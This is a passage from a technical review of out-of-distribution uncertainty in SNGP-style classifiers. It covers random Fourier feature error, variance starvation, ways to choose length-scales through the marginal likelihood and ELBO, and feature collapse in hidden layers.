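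With 1,024 random frequencies, this would happen only for an input extremely far from the training data. But the approximate correlation still keeps fluctuating instead of settling at zero, and with many training examples these small errors add up.

### The error in the kernel

Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, worked out how large the fluctuations are. With σ = 1 and the random phases that SNGP uses, the approximate correlation between two inputs a distance r apart has variance

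(1/D) [1 + ½ exp(−2r²/ℓ²) − exp(−r²/ℓ²)]

With D = 1,024 random features, the standard deviation of the approximate correlation is 0.022 at r = 0, 0.026 at one length-scale and 0.031, or 1/√D, far away. The exact correlation at five length-scales is about 0.000004, so the approximate value there is almost entirely error.

Rahimi and Recht did prove a guarantee for the largest error over all pairs of inputs, but only within a bounded region. Sutherland and Schneider give a version for features with random phases. If h(x) has q entries and the region has diameter R, the probability that the largest error reaches ε is at most

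98 (√q R / ℓε)² exp(−Dε² / 32(q + 1))

The proof covers the region with a finite grid, shows that the error is probably small at every grid point, and bounds how fast the error can change between them. A larger region needs more grid points, and an unbounded one needs infinitely many. No proof could extend the result to an unbounded region, because any finite set of cosines eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting values.

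The guarantee is also weak at the sizes people use. Layer-normalized representations with 128 entries lie in a region of diameter 22.6. With ℓ = 2, even the sharper form of Sutherland and Schneider's bound guarantees that every error is below 0.1 with 95% probability only when there are about 2.4 million features. The typical error for a single pair is much smaller than this worst-case bound suggests.

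### Effective dimension

The precision matrix of the output weights is I + G, where G is the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the training examples. In a direction where G has eigenvalue g, the data reduce the variance of the weights from 1 to 1/(1 + g). The effective dimension adds up these reductions over all D directions:

d = Σⱼ gⱼ / (1 + gⱼ)

(In the discussion of length-scales, d was the number of entries in h(x).) A direction with g = 100 adds 0.99 to d, and one with g = 0.1 adds 0.09, so d is roughly the number of directions that the training data determine well. It is easy to compute for a trained classifier because it equals D minus the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, which the classifier already uses for its predictions.

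Now take an input many length-scales from all the data. Its D cosines have phases spread around the whole circle, so each feature has an average square of σ²/D and different features are uncorrelated. The average of v(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) over such inputs is then σ²/D times the sum of the diagonal of Σ, which gives

v ≈ σ²(1 − d/D)

With D = 1,024 random features, the variance far from the training data is 80% of its ceiling, σ², at d = 200 and 12% at d = 900. This underestimation is called variance starvation. An exact Gaussian process has infinitely many features, so d/D is zero and the variance returns to σ².

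The formula is an estimate that holds as a long-run average if h(x) moves away from the training data in a straight line, though individual inputs scatter around it. With layer normalization, h(x) cannot move away indefinitely, so the estimate holds only if unrelated representations are many length-scales apart. They are at ℓ = 2, but under the dimension-scaled rule they are only two length-scales apart.

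### Logits that do not fade

The mean logit has the same problem. Far away, φ(x)·β̂ has an average square of σ²‖β̂‖²/D. Suppose that β̂ lies entirely in d directions pinned down by the data, and that the training features are spread evenly over those directions. The average squared logit on the training data is then σ²‖β̂‖²/d. If the fitted logits there are about 4 in size, the typical size far away is

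4 √(d/D)

or about 1.8 at d = 200. The next table combines both estimates with the mean-field formula for two classes, holding d fixed as σ changes.

| Effective dimension d | Share of the variance ceiling | Leftover logit | Confidence, σ = 1 | Confidence, σ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 2.8 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
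| 900 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The exact model's confidence would be 0.50 in every row. At d = 900 and σ = 1, the classifier is about as confident far from the training data as on it. The leftover logit is also harder to reduce than the loss of variance, because it shrinks only with the square root of d/D. At d = 50 the variance is almost intact, but the confidence at σ = 1 is still 0.68.

The assumption of even spreading is the weakest part of this estimate, because training features usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If the directions with the most variation can separate the classes, small weights are enough and the leftover logits are smaller than in the table. The leftover logits are larger if the fit relies on directions with little variation, because it then needs larger weights.

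### Short length-scales and confident labels

A shorter length-scale raises d. Training examples within a small fraction of a length-scale of each other have nearly the same features, so together they constrain about one direction. If ℓ shrinks until they are several length-scales apart, each constrains a separate direction. A length-scale that is too short therefore makes the model treat familiar inputs as distant, and it also lowers the variance on inputs that really are distant, because fewer directions in the random-feature space remain unconstrained.

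The p(1 − p) weights have the opposite effect. Because d cannot exceed the sum of the eigenvalues of G, it is at most about σ² times the sum of the weights. In the earlier network, p was 0.9999 on every training example and the weights added up to about 5, so with σ = 1, d is at most about five directions.

The table gives rough values for D = 1,024 when 50,000 training examples are divided equally among places so far apart that they are uncorrelated. The calculation treats the features at different places as independent random vectors. The first two rows use a weight of 1 for every example, as some implementations do. A shorter length-scale can increase the number of places from 10 to 500 by splitting each of ten clusters into 50 uncorrelated pieces.

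| Places | Weight per example | σ | d | Variance at the data | Variance far away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 490 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| 500 | 0.001 (p = 0.999) | 1 | 44 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.001 (p = 0.999) | 10 | 430 | 8.5 | 58 |

With confident labels, the variance far from the data returns to 96% of the ceiling, but the variance at the data is nearly as high. Raising σ to 10 restores the contrast between the two, as in the previous section, but it also raises d again. The variance far from the data is then 58, compared with 100 for an exact Gaussian process.

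Variance starvation does not necessarily ruin the ranking of inputs. In the second row, the variance far from the data is half of what it should be but still about 50 times the variance at the data. Milder starvation is enough to distort probabilities computed from the variance and the decisions of any detector with a fixed threshold. The variance is higher far from the data only because Σ shrinks some directions more than others, so a posterior with the same variance in every direction would give nearly the same v(x) everywhere.

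### Demonstrations

*Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues, 2020) compared an exact Gaussian process with one built from 2,000 random Fourier features. The approximation worked well with 4 observations, but with 1,000 its predictions away from the data were visibly worse, even though there were twice as many features as observations.

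Their explanation is that cosines suit the prior but not the posterior. Before any data arrive, the function behaves the same way everywhere, as a sum of cosines does. The data should then change what is known only in one region. But every cosine extends across the whole space, so a local correction requires many of them to cancel everywhere else.

Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, shows the effect with 500 features and 5,000 observations placed close together. Away from the data, the model extrapolates arbitrarily and its uncertainty is too low. He writes that a good approximation often needs many more features than observations. The estimate above depends instead on d, which largely redundant observations like his should raise only slowly. His example therefore suggests that the estimate may be too optimistic for inputs just outside the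 data, where the phases have not yet spread around the circle.

Liu and colleagues' toy regression for SNGP shows a milder version of the problem. They trained on points from two clusters on a line and made predictions from −12 to 12. Their random-feature layer closely followed the exact Gaussian process, apart from what they call "periodic artifacts". They present the result as evidence that the layer is distance-aware, which seems fair for that range.

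All three demonstrations use regression, where confident labels cannot reduce variance starvation. They show that the problem exists, but not how severe it is in a trained classifier.

More recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and may earn a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Radji and Maillard, 2026) computes this bonus as ½ log(1 + v), where v comes from 1,024 random Fourier features and every observation has a weight of 1. With σ = 1, the far-field estimate of the bonus for a completely new state starts at 0.35 and falls to 0.30 at d = 200 and 0.06 at d = 900.

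Radji and Maillard update the precision matrix with only 6.25% of the visited states, mainly to stop the bonus from shrinking towards zero too quickly. The bonus should shrink for states the agent has visited, but variance starvation would also lower it for states the agent has never seen. Their method still performed competitively with neural-network exploration methods, so any remaining starvation did not prevent it from exploring well.

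Their error bound gives little reassurance about this. It assumes a bounded set of states and a regularization strength proportional to the number of observations n. The experiments instead fix that strength at 1, in which case the bound on the variance error grows like n².

### More features and better frequencies

The simplest remedy is a larger D. If d stays at 900, keeping the variance far from the data at 90% of the ceiling takes 9,000 features. The matrix then has 81 million entries instead of one million, and inverting it takes about 680 times as long. Reducing the leftover logits from 1.8 to 0.5 at d = 200 takes even more features, about 12,800.

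Replacing the random phases with pairs of sines and cosines requires no extra computation and makes the approximate correlation of an input with itself exact. Sutherland and Schneider prove that for the RBF kernel this version always has the lower error at the same D, and the 2025 thesis *Scalable Gaussian Processes* also recommends it for its lower variance. Far from the data, however, the approximate correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√D in both versions, so the change does not prevent starvation.

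Quadrature methods choose the frequencies by numerical integration instead of at random. Li, Balakirsky and Mak (2023), in *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, tested several of them on 5,000 training points. Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a common rule, showed variance starvation in the sparse region, as random features did, and Gauss–Legendre did slightly better. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the rules fitting polynomials to a function that oscillates quickly when the length-scale is short, and they propose a rule that fits cosines.

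Their quadrature rule works well in low dimensions, but the number of frequencies it needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Even the coarsest version would need 2¹²⁷ frequencies for a hidden representation with 128 entries. Quadrature still produces a finite sum of cosines, so it is accurate only over a bounded range of distances.

### Features that fade with distance

The Nyström method builds its features from kernel values at a selected set of training points, so the features fade to zero far from those points. Used alone, that would be disastrous, because the variance would fade to zero too. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, use a formula that adds back the missing prior variance:

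v(x) = k(x, x) − φ(x)ᵀφ(x) + λ φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹φ(x)

Here λ is the noise variance, and the rows of Φ are the features of the training inputs. Far from the training data, only k(x, x) = σ² remains. When the only training point is also the selected point, the formula gives the variance of the exact Gaussian process.

The same correction has almost no effect on random Fourier features, because their φ(x)·φ(x) is already close to σ² everywhere. The Nyström method also requires selecting and storing training points. In a neural classifier, their hidden representations would have to be recomputed whenever the hidden layers change.

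Inducing-point methods similarly summarize the data by a distribution over the function's values at m chosen locations, then use the exact kernel to predict everywhere else. Far from those locations, the kernel values vanish and the variance returns to σ². Training on n observations takes time proportional to nm². Wilson and colleagues used only 8 locations in their comparison. *Variational Fourier features for Gaussian processes* (2016) replaces the locations with Fourier-based summaries of the function, which approached the exact posterior faster than ordinary inducing points on a small classification problem.

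Liu and colleagues have two objections to inducing points. In their toy regression, the mean prediction away from the data depended on where the inducing points lay and did not return to zero, although they say a more modern treatment may fix this. The problem probably concerns moderate distances or details of the setup, since the mean must eventually return to zero under an RBF kernel with a zero prior mean. They also consider such models too computationally demanding for tasks with many classes, such as ImageNet.

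### Random features for the prior only

Wilson and colleagues' own remedy keeps random features for the part they represent well. It draws whole functions from the posterior in three steps:

1. Draw a function from the prior, using random Fourier features.
2. Find how far it misses the observations, allowing for noise, or a sampled set of values at the inducing points.
3. Correct the misses by adding exact kernel functions centred on those points.

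Far from the data, the kernel functions vanish and each draw reverts to a draw from the prior, so the draws have the full variance σ². The method produces samples rather than a variance formula, so the variance has to be estimated, and an estimate from 100 draws has a standard error of about 14%. The correction also requires solving a linear system over the training or inducing points.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) replaces the kernel correction with a trained network. The method adds a fixed random Fourier function to the network's output and trains the network so that the sum fits the data, repeating this for several random functions. The sums agree near the data but can disagree elsewhere. On a synthetic regression task, the method's uncertainty grew with distance from the data, while an ordinary ensemble and a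 version with random ReLU functions became too certain between clusters. Unlike a kernel correction, a trained network is not guaranteed to fade to zero far from the data.

Another approach treats the random frequencies as uncertain. *Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* (2026) predicts with several draws of the frequencies and adds the variance between their mean predictions to the usual variance. If leftover logits of about 1.8 were independent between draws, this would add about 3.1 to the variance far from the data, and averaging the draws would shrink the leftover logits. Every prediction requires a separate set of features for each draw.

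## Learning the length-scale and output-scale from data

The training data seem a natural place to look for good values of ℓ and σ, but the training loss can't choose either of them. Take a regression model on fixed inputs that minimizes the squared error divided by 2s² plus the penalty ½‖β‖². At the best weights, the loss is

½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

where K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs. K is proportional to σ², so raising σ always lowers this value. With a single observation of 3 and s² = 0.01, the loss is 4.5 at σ = 1 and 0.045 at σ = 10.

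As σ grows, smaller weights can produce the same function, so the penalty's effect shrinks toward zero. Without a penalty, an exact RBF model can fit any training set with distinct inputs perfectly at any ℓ, so the loss can be made equally low at every length-scale. The same is true of cross-entropy when the model can separate the training classes.

### A validation set or the marginal likelihood

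Held-out data from the training distribution can supply the missing penalty, although they mostly reveal when a length-scale is too short rather than too long. The search also takes a lot of compute if every candidate needs its own training run. *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports that SNGP adds five hyperparameters to a network, so a grid with five values for each would take 3,125 runs. Harvey and colleagues timed a smaller search over two weight penalties and the learning rate of a 50-layer image network, which took 144 runs and 88.5 hours.

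The search takes much less compute if the hidden layers stay frozen, because each candidate then needs only a new output layer. *Fast and Fourier Features for Transfer Learning of Interatomic Potentials* (Novelli, Meanti and colleagues, 2025) puts random Fourier features on top of a frozen network to predict the forces between atoms. Training took a few minutes per metal, including all hyperparameter tuning. Search is still current practice when the hidden layers are trained too. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) uses it to tune SNGP's length-scale, together with a ridge penalty that plays much the same role as σ.

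The marginal likelihood needs no held-out data. It is the probability density of the observed training values under the prior, averaged over all the functions the prior allows. For regression its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (N/2) log 2π

The first term, the negative of the training loss, measures fit, and the second penalizes complexity. A prior that allows many different functions has a large determinant because it spreads its probability over many possible data sets, leaving little for the observed one. Raising σ improves the first term but worsens the second, so σ no longer grows without limit.

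The next table shows the effect of ℓ for two observations one unit apart, with σ = 1 and s² = 0.01. It leaves out the constant last term.

| Length-scale ℓ | Complexity term | Total for values 1 and 1 | Total for values 1 and −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | −0.01 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.18 | −7.1 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 1.11 | −48 |

The complexity term always favors a longer ℓ. Two equal values agree with it, while two opposite values make a long ℓ very costly.

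The marginal likelihood sets ℓ by how quickly the labels change across the training data. The resulting ℓ may not match the distance at which an input becomes OOD. If each class forms a compact cluster far from the others, a long ℓ explains the labels well but also keeps the model confident far into the empty space around the clusters. Like a validation set, the marginal likelihood contains no information about inputs outside the training domain.

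For regression with fixed random features, the calculation takes about as long as computing the posterior, since both use the same D × D matrix. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a procedure for molecular energies that requires even less computation. It fits the kernel's hyperparameters with an exact Gaussian process on a small, diverse subset of the data, then builds the random-feature model on all the data.

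Class labels require an approximation. With two classes, the Laplace approximation gives

log p(y) ≈ Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ) − ½‖β̂‖² + ½ log det Σ

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the fitted probability of the correct class. SNGP already computes Σ, so evaluating this formula for frozen hidden layers would cost little more than fitting the output layer.

### When the hidden layers train too

Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a network and trains the network's weights, along with the length-scale and output-scale, by maximizing the marginal likelihood. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found that the marginal likelihood's complexity term, which was supposed to prevent overfitting, can make it worse than in an ordinary network.

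If the model learns σ and the noise variance, the fit term provably equals −N/2 at the optimum, whatever the kernel. The kernel then affects the optimized objective only through the complexity term, which improves as training points become more correlated. A network with thousands of weights can make nearly all the training points highly correlated while still fitting the labels.

*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same argument would apply to an ordinary RBF kernel, which in practice does not learn enormous length-scales. The best σ depends on ℓ and on the data, so the complexity term still reflects how well the kernel fits the data. The two-point example supports this. For the values 1 and −1, with the noise variance kept at 1% of σ², the best σ² is about 1 at ℓ = 0.3 and about 50 at ℓ = 7. Even with the best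 σ² at each length-scale, the log marginal likelihood is 2.3 lower at ℓ = 7.

The reply seems right about ℓ, but less reassuring about a trained network. Changing ℓ affects every pair of points at once, so increasing the correlation between points with the same label also increases it between points with opposite labels. A network can avoid this by moving each class towards its own point in the hidden space, which gives it the advantage in the table's third column without the disadvantage in the fourth. Training on the labels doesn't penalize the network for placing OOD inputs near those points.

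Ober and colleagues' image experiments fit this account. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then either froze it and fitted only the Gaussian process, or trained both together on a lower bound of the marginal likelihood. With batches of 100 images, the average log-probability of the correct test label was −1.14 for the frozen network and −1.13 for the joint one. With batches of 500, which add less noise to training, it was −1.07 for the frozen network and −1.45 for the joint one. The joint model had the better bound in both cases, so a better marginal likelihood did not mean better predictions.

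The frozen version, which fixes the network and learns only a few kernel hyperparameters, is close to what an SNGP user would need. Ober and colleagues consider the marginal likelihood generally reliable for choosing a small number of hyperparameters. They also found that sampling the network's weights instead of optimizing them removed the overfitting in a one-dimensional example, but sampling takes a lot of computation for large networks.

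Another option is to restrict the hidden layers with spectral normalization. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) do this in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, using inducing points and learning ℓ and σ along with the other parameters. They start ℓ at the average distance between the hidden representations of a random subset of the training data. For unrelated, layer-normalized representations with 640 entries, that would be about 36, twice the dimension-scaled rule's 17.9. Their classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.958, so learning the scales is at least compatible with good detection. The experiment doesn't show whether learning ℓ works better than fixing it at a well-chosen value. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) agrees that spectral normalization should make it harder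 for the marginal likelihood to correlate all the points, but leaves open whether other failures remain.

### The data-emphasized bound

The marginal likelihood is hard to compute for a network with millions of weights, so researchers often maximize a lower bound on it, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Let q be an approximate posterior over the weights β, and let p be the prior. The bound is

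E_q[ Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | β) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first part is larger when the weights explain the data better. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. Gradient ascent can adjust q, ℓ, σ and the noise variance in a single training run, without a validation set.

Harvey and colleagues study what happens when q is very simple and the model has many more weights than training examples. Their q is an isotropic Gaussian N(μ, tI), with a separate mean for every weight but one variance t for all of them. For regression on D random features with prior N(0, I), the parts of the bound that contain t are

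−½ [ t·tr(ΦΦᵀ)/s² + Dt − D log t ]

where Φ stacks the features of the N training inputs. The trace tr(ΦΦᵀ) is the sum of φ(xᵢ)·φ(xᵢ), which is approximately Nσ². Setting the derivative to zero gives their first lemma:

t = D / (D + Nσ²/s²)

As D grows with N fixed, t approaches the prior variance of 1, because the penalty for moving away from the prior adds up over D weights while the reward for fitting the data comes from only N examples.

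With N = 20, σ = 1 and s² = 0.01, t is 0.34 for 1,024 features and 0.998 for a million. Even 0.34 is far too large near the data, where the exact posterior variance of the function is at most about 0.01. If the hyperparameters are also chosen by maximizing the bound, shrinking σ or raising s² can reduce the penalty for this excess variance, which attributes signal to noise. Harvey and colleagues saw severe underfitting of this kind in a 50-layer network fine-tuned on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where the solution with the better ELBO had only 28.6% test accuracy.

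Their remedy multiplies the likelihood part of the bound by κ = D/N, as if the training set contained κ copies of every example. In the formula for t, the term Nσ²/s² becomes Dσ²/s², and D cancels. The second lemma follows:

t = 1 / (1 + σ²/s²) = s² / (s² + σ²)

This stays below 1 no matter how many weights the model has. In the CIFAR-10 example, the solution with the better data-emphasized bound had a test accuracy of 87.3%. For the image network, grid search took 88.5 hours, while the new method took 2.2 hours, including a search over four learning rates, and gave comparable accuracy.

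Harvey and colleagues also tried the method on a small problem with random features. They drew 20 observations of y = sin(3x) with noise of variance 0.01, used 1,024 features (κ = 51.2), and learned ℓ, σ and the noise level by gradient ascent. The standard bound underfitted. The data-emphasized bound came closest to the exact posterior near the data, ahead of two Laplace methods that allowed each weight its own variance, but it gave too small a variance far from the data.

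Substituting the best q into the data-emphasized bound shows how it chooses ℓ. Up to the approximation of the trace, the result is

−½ [ D log 2π(s² + σ²) + yᵀ(K + (Ns²/D)I)⁻¹y ]

The first term keeps σ from growing without limit, but it doesn't contain ℓ. In an exact marginal likelihood, the determinant term favors a longer ℓ. That effect is missing here, so ℓ depends on the fit term alone. For noise-free values sampled densely from an RBF Gaussian process, the fit term is best on average at the true length-scale divided by √2, which is about 30% too short. Noise in the data should shorten the estimate further.

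### One variance for every direction

The low variance far from the data follows directly from the shape of q. The variance of the function at x is

v(x) = t φ(x)·φ(x)

and φ(x)·φ(x) is close to σ² for every input. With σ = 1 and s = 0.1, the second lemma gives v ≈ 0.0099 everywhere. An exact Gaussian process also gives 0.0099 at a lone training point, which may be why the approximation looks good near the data. Many length-scales away, the exact variance is 1, about a hundred times as large.

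With 1,024 features, the variance v(x) varies by about 2% between inputs, but this variation is random-feature error and is unrelated to the training data. Using v(x) to detect OOD inputs would be no better than guessing, whatever length-scale ℓ the model learned.

In a two-class classifier, the mean-field formula would then divide every logit by nearly the same number, which is temperature scaling. The mean logit can still shrink with distance, so the classifier may become less confident on distant inputs. But it can't distinguish the shoe from the smudged digit, because both get the same variance.

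Better optimization wouldn't help, because the 20 observations constrain at most 20 of the 1,024 feature directions. The exact posterior has a small variance in some of the 1,024 directions and the prior variance of 1 in the rest, and a single variance can't represent both. Harvey and colleagues leave low-rank and full covariance matrices to later work.

A simple repair would be to keep the learned ℓ, σ and s and then compute the full covariance once:

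Σ = (I + ΦᵀΦ/s²)⁻¹

Harvey and colleagues show that optimizing the standard bound gives exactly this when q may have any covariance. In their small problem, it would bring the variance far from the data back to at least 98% of σ². The likelihood weight must be set back to 1 for this step. Otherwise the covariance would be computed as if every observation appeared 51 times, and it would be overconfident near the data.

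For an SNGP classifier, the full covariance would be the Laplace matrix with its p(1 − p) weights. This matrix is practical to compute with 1,024 features, but the choice of κ is less clear. With 50,000 training images and only the output layer counted, κ = D/N is 0.02, so the data would have almost no influence. The rule is meant for models with many more weights than examples, so it makes sense only if both D and q include the hidden-layer weights.

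Harvey and colleagues suggest their bound as a direct improvement to SNGP and define a random-feature classifier, but there seems to be no published test that learns the scales this way, computes a full covariance and measures OOD detection. In related work, *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) trains a variational posterior over a classifier's last layer and reports better calibration and OOD detection, but its features come from an ordinary network and involve no length-scale. With frozen hidden layers and 1,024 random features, the Laplace marginal likelihood looks like a more direct way to choose ℓ and σ, because it uses the same covariance matrix as the predictions.

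### Several length-scales at once

A model can also use several length-scales at once. If a third of the random frequencies use ℓ = 1, a third ℓ = 4 and a third ℓ = 16, the features approximate the average of three RBF kernels. *RANDSMAPs* (Patsatzis, Russo and colleagues, 2026) proves that such multi-scale features converge to a sum of Gaussian kernels as their number grows. The paper uses these features to reconstruct images and traffic densities from a few coordinates, not for classification.

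The following variances are for one training point, with σ = 1 and s² = 0.01.

| Distance | ℓ = 4 only | Equal mix of ℓ = 1, 4 and 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mixture spreads the rise in variance over a wider range of distances, so the variance still separates an input at distance 8 from one at distance 16. The drawback is that the mean fades more slowly and is still 20% of the observed value at distance 16. The mixture also applies the same kernel everywhere, so it doesn't give a tight class a shorter length-scale than a spread-out one.

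The spectral mixture kernel is more general. Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, give its one-dimensional form as

k(r) = Σ_q w_q exp(−2π²b_q²r²) cos(2πμ_q r)

Each component of a spectral mixture kernel has a weight w_q, a centre frequency μ_q and a bandwidth b_q. If every μ_q is zero, the kernel is a mixture of RBF kernels with length-scales 1/(2πb_q). With enough components and unrestricted centre frequencies, a spectral mixture can approximate any continuous stationary kernel, but only over a bounded range of distances. A component with a nonzero centre frequency and a small bandwidth makes the correlation fall and then rise again with distance, so the model can have low uncertainty far from the data, as with the periodic kernel of D'Angelo and Henning.

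Sharma and colleagues train a decoder to read such a kernel from the internal activations of a frozen network that had learned to make predictions on many synthetic data sets. The kernel then does not have to be fitted to each new data set. On regression tasks, the resulting Gaussian process was competitive with deep kernel learning and random Fourier features and used about 1/200 of the computation.

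### Learned frequencies and periodic activations

Training can adjust the random frequencies as well as their overall scale. With 1,024 features and hidden representations of 128 entries, this adds 131,072 hyperparameters instead of one, which is the situation Ober and colleagues warn about. The fit also constrains the kernel only at distances that occur between training points, so frequencies that suit the training data may give correlations that rise again at larger distances.

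Learning ℓ together with the frequency matrix A adds an ambiguity, because doubling both leaves the features unchanged. *Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* reports that this joint optimization is often unstable. Its method learns the frequencies' directions at a fixed average length and their scale in a separate matrix, with a prior that pushes the directions apart. It had lower prediction error than fixed RBF frequencies on three of four regression data sets and tied on the fourth. The average log-probability of the test values improved on two data sets and got slightly worse on the other two, so the gain in accuracy did not always bring better uncertainty estimates.

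Meronen, Trapp and Solin, in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021), treat the frequencies as ordinary network weights with a prior. A hidden unit computes √2 sin(wx + b), with b uniform over a full period. As with random Fourier features, the kernel of an infinitely wide network is the average of cos(w(x − x')) over w, so the prior on the weights determines the kernel. A Gaussian prior gives the RBF kernel. A Student-t prior with 2ν degrees of freedom gives a Matérn kernel, whose functions are rougher when ν is small. The roughest case they list, a Cauchy prior with ν = ½, gives exp(−r/ℓ). Again with σ = 1 and s² = 0.01, the variance a tenth of a length-scale from a single training point is 0.19 with this kernel and 0.02 with the RBF kernel. The variance therefore depends on the shape of the kernel as well as on ℓ, especially for inputs close to the data.

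Meronen and colleagues also show that triangle waves and a periodic version of ReLU give nearly the same kernels. In a test with rotated handwritten digits, all their models had similar accuracy, but the ReLU network stayed overconfident as the digits turned, while the models with periodic activations did not. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the ReLU model's variance was higher on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN, even though CIFAR-100 is more similar to the training data.

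The kernel describes the network only before training. After training, the result depends on how well the approximate posterior captures the uncertainty in the weights. Meronen and colleagues found that this uncertainty was harder to capture with periodic activations than with the usual ones. Two common approximations often estimated the uncertainty in the phases b poorly, so the networks needed relatively many hidden units. With a more accurate sampling method, 30 units were enough for a small two-dimensional problem.

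## Whether the hidden layers preserve distance between inputs

Every length-scale in the earlier sections applies to distances between hidden representations. If the hidden layers give an OOD input nearly the same representation as a training input, the output layer treats the two as neighbours, whatever its length-scale.

### Feature collapse

If inputs have two coordinates, with one class around (3, 0) and the other around (−3, 0), a network could separate the classes with h(x) = x₁, which drops the second coordinate. The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 1000) then have the same representation, so they get the same random features, mean logit and variance. Changing ℓ or σ, adding features or switching to an exact Gaussian process can't distinguish them, because all of these operate on h(x). The output layer never receives the difference between the inputs, whereas in the first section's example of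 a dense layer, h(x) contained the difference and the output layer discarded it.

Researchers call this feature collapse. The labels don't depend on x₂, so keeping it doesn't lower the training loss. Liu and colleagues add that pushing the cross-entropy towards zero stretches the hidden space along the few directions that separate the classes, which leaves the network insensitive to other directions. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links this to neural collapse, the tendency of trained networks to map all inputs of a class to nearly the same point.

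Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on two round clusters in the plane. An unconstrained network collapsed the whole plane onto a line and mapped a marked point from a region without training data onto one of the classes. A network with the constraints described below kept the points' relative positions.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal whether the hidden layers preserve distance between inputs. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this with two small networks trained on two moons, a toy problem in which the two classes form interlocking crescents. The networks performed equally well on the test data, although one gave the two classes strongly correlated representations.

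### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual remedy is to require that the hidden layers neither shrink nor stretch distances too much. For constants 0 < L₁ < L₂ and every pair of inputs,

L₁ d(x, x') ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x')

This is the bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound rules out exact collapse, and the upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from moving the representation far. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls the two properties sensitivity and smoothness. In the example above, h(x) = x₁ violates the lower bound for every positive L₁.

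Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a learned correction g to their input, so that a block computes x + g(x). Suppose g is α-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most α times any change in its input. By the triangle inequality, two inputs a distance r apart leave the block at least r − αr and at most r + αr apart. Liu and colleagues count L − 1 hidden blocks, and multiplying the bounds over all of them gives

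L₁ = (1 − α)^(L−1) and L₂ = (1 + α)^(L−1)

The theorem is correct for α < 1, but it guarantees very little for a deep network. These are the bounds for 12 blocks:

| α | Lower bound L₁ | Upper bound L₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |

Liu and colleagues state the result for α ≤ 1, but at α = 1 the lower bound is zero, which allows the hidden layers to map different inputs to the same point.

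A shorter length-scale would make up for a small L₁ if the network shrank all distances equally, but the theorem also allows networks that shrink some distances and stretch others. For example, every block could use g(x) = (0.9x₁, −0.9x₂). After 12 such blocks, the first coordinate is multiplied by about 2,200 and the second by 10⁻¹². The inputs (3, 0) and (3, 1000) end up a billionth of a unit apart, so their RBF kernel value is effectively the same as if they had been mapped to a single point. Keeping α near 0.1 would prevent this, but each block could then change its input only slightly.

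The proposition also requires the input and the hidden representation to have the same dimension. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that image networks do not meet this requirement, and that no map to a lower-dimensional space can be bi-Lipschitz.

Their informal argument also gives a way to find pairs of distant images with nearly the same h(x). A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, and a typical last hidden layer has 640 entries. At any image there are therefore at least 2,432 independent directions in which a small step changes h(x) by at most an amount proportional to the square of the step's length. After C/ε steps of length ε along such directions, recomputed at each step and never doubling back, the image has moved a distance of order C, while h(x) has changed only by an amount of order Cε, which shorter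 steps make as small as one likes. This shows that the theorem can't be the reason these classifiers work on images, but not that two natural photographs collapse, since the resulting image may look like noise.

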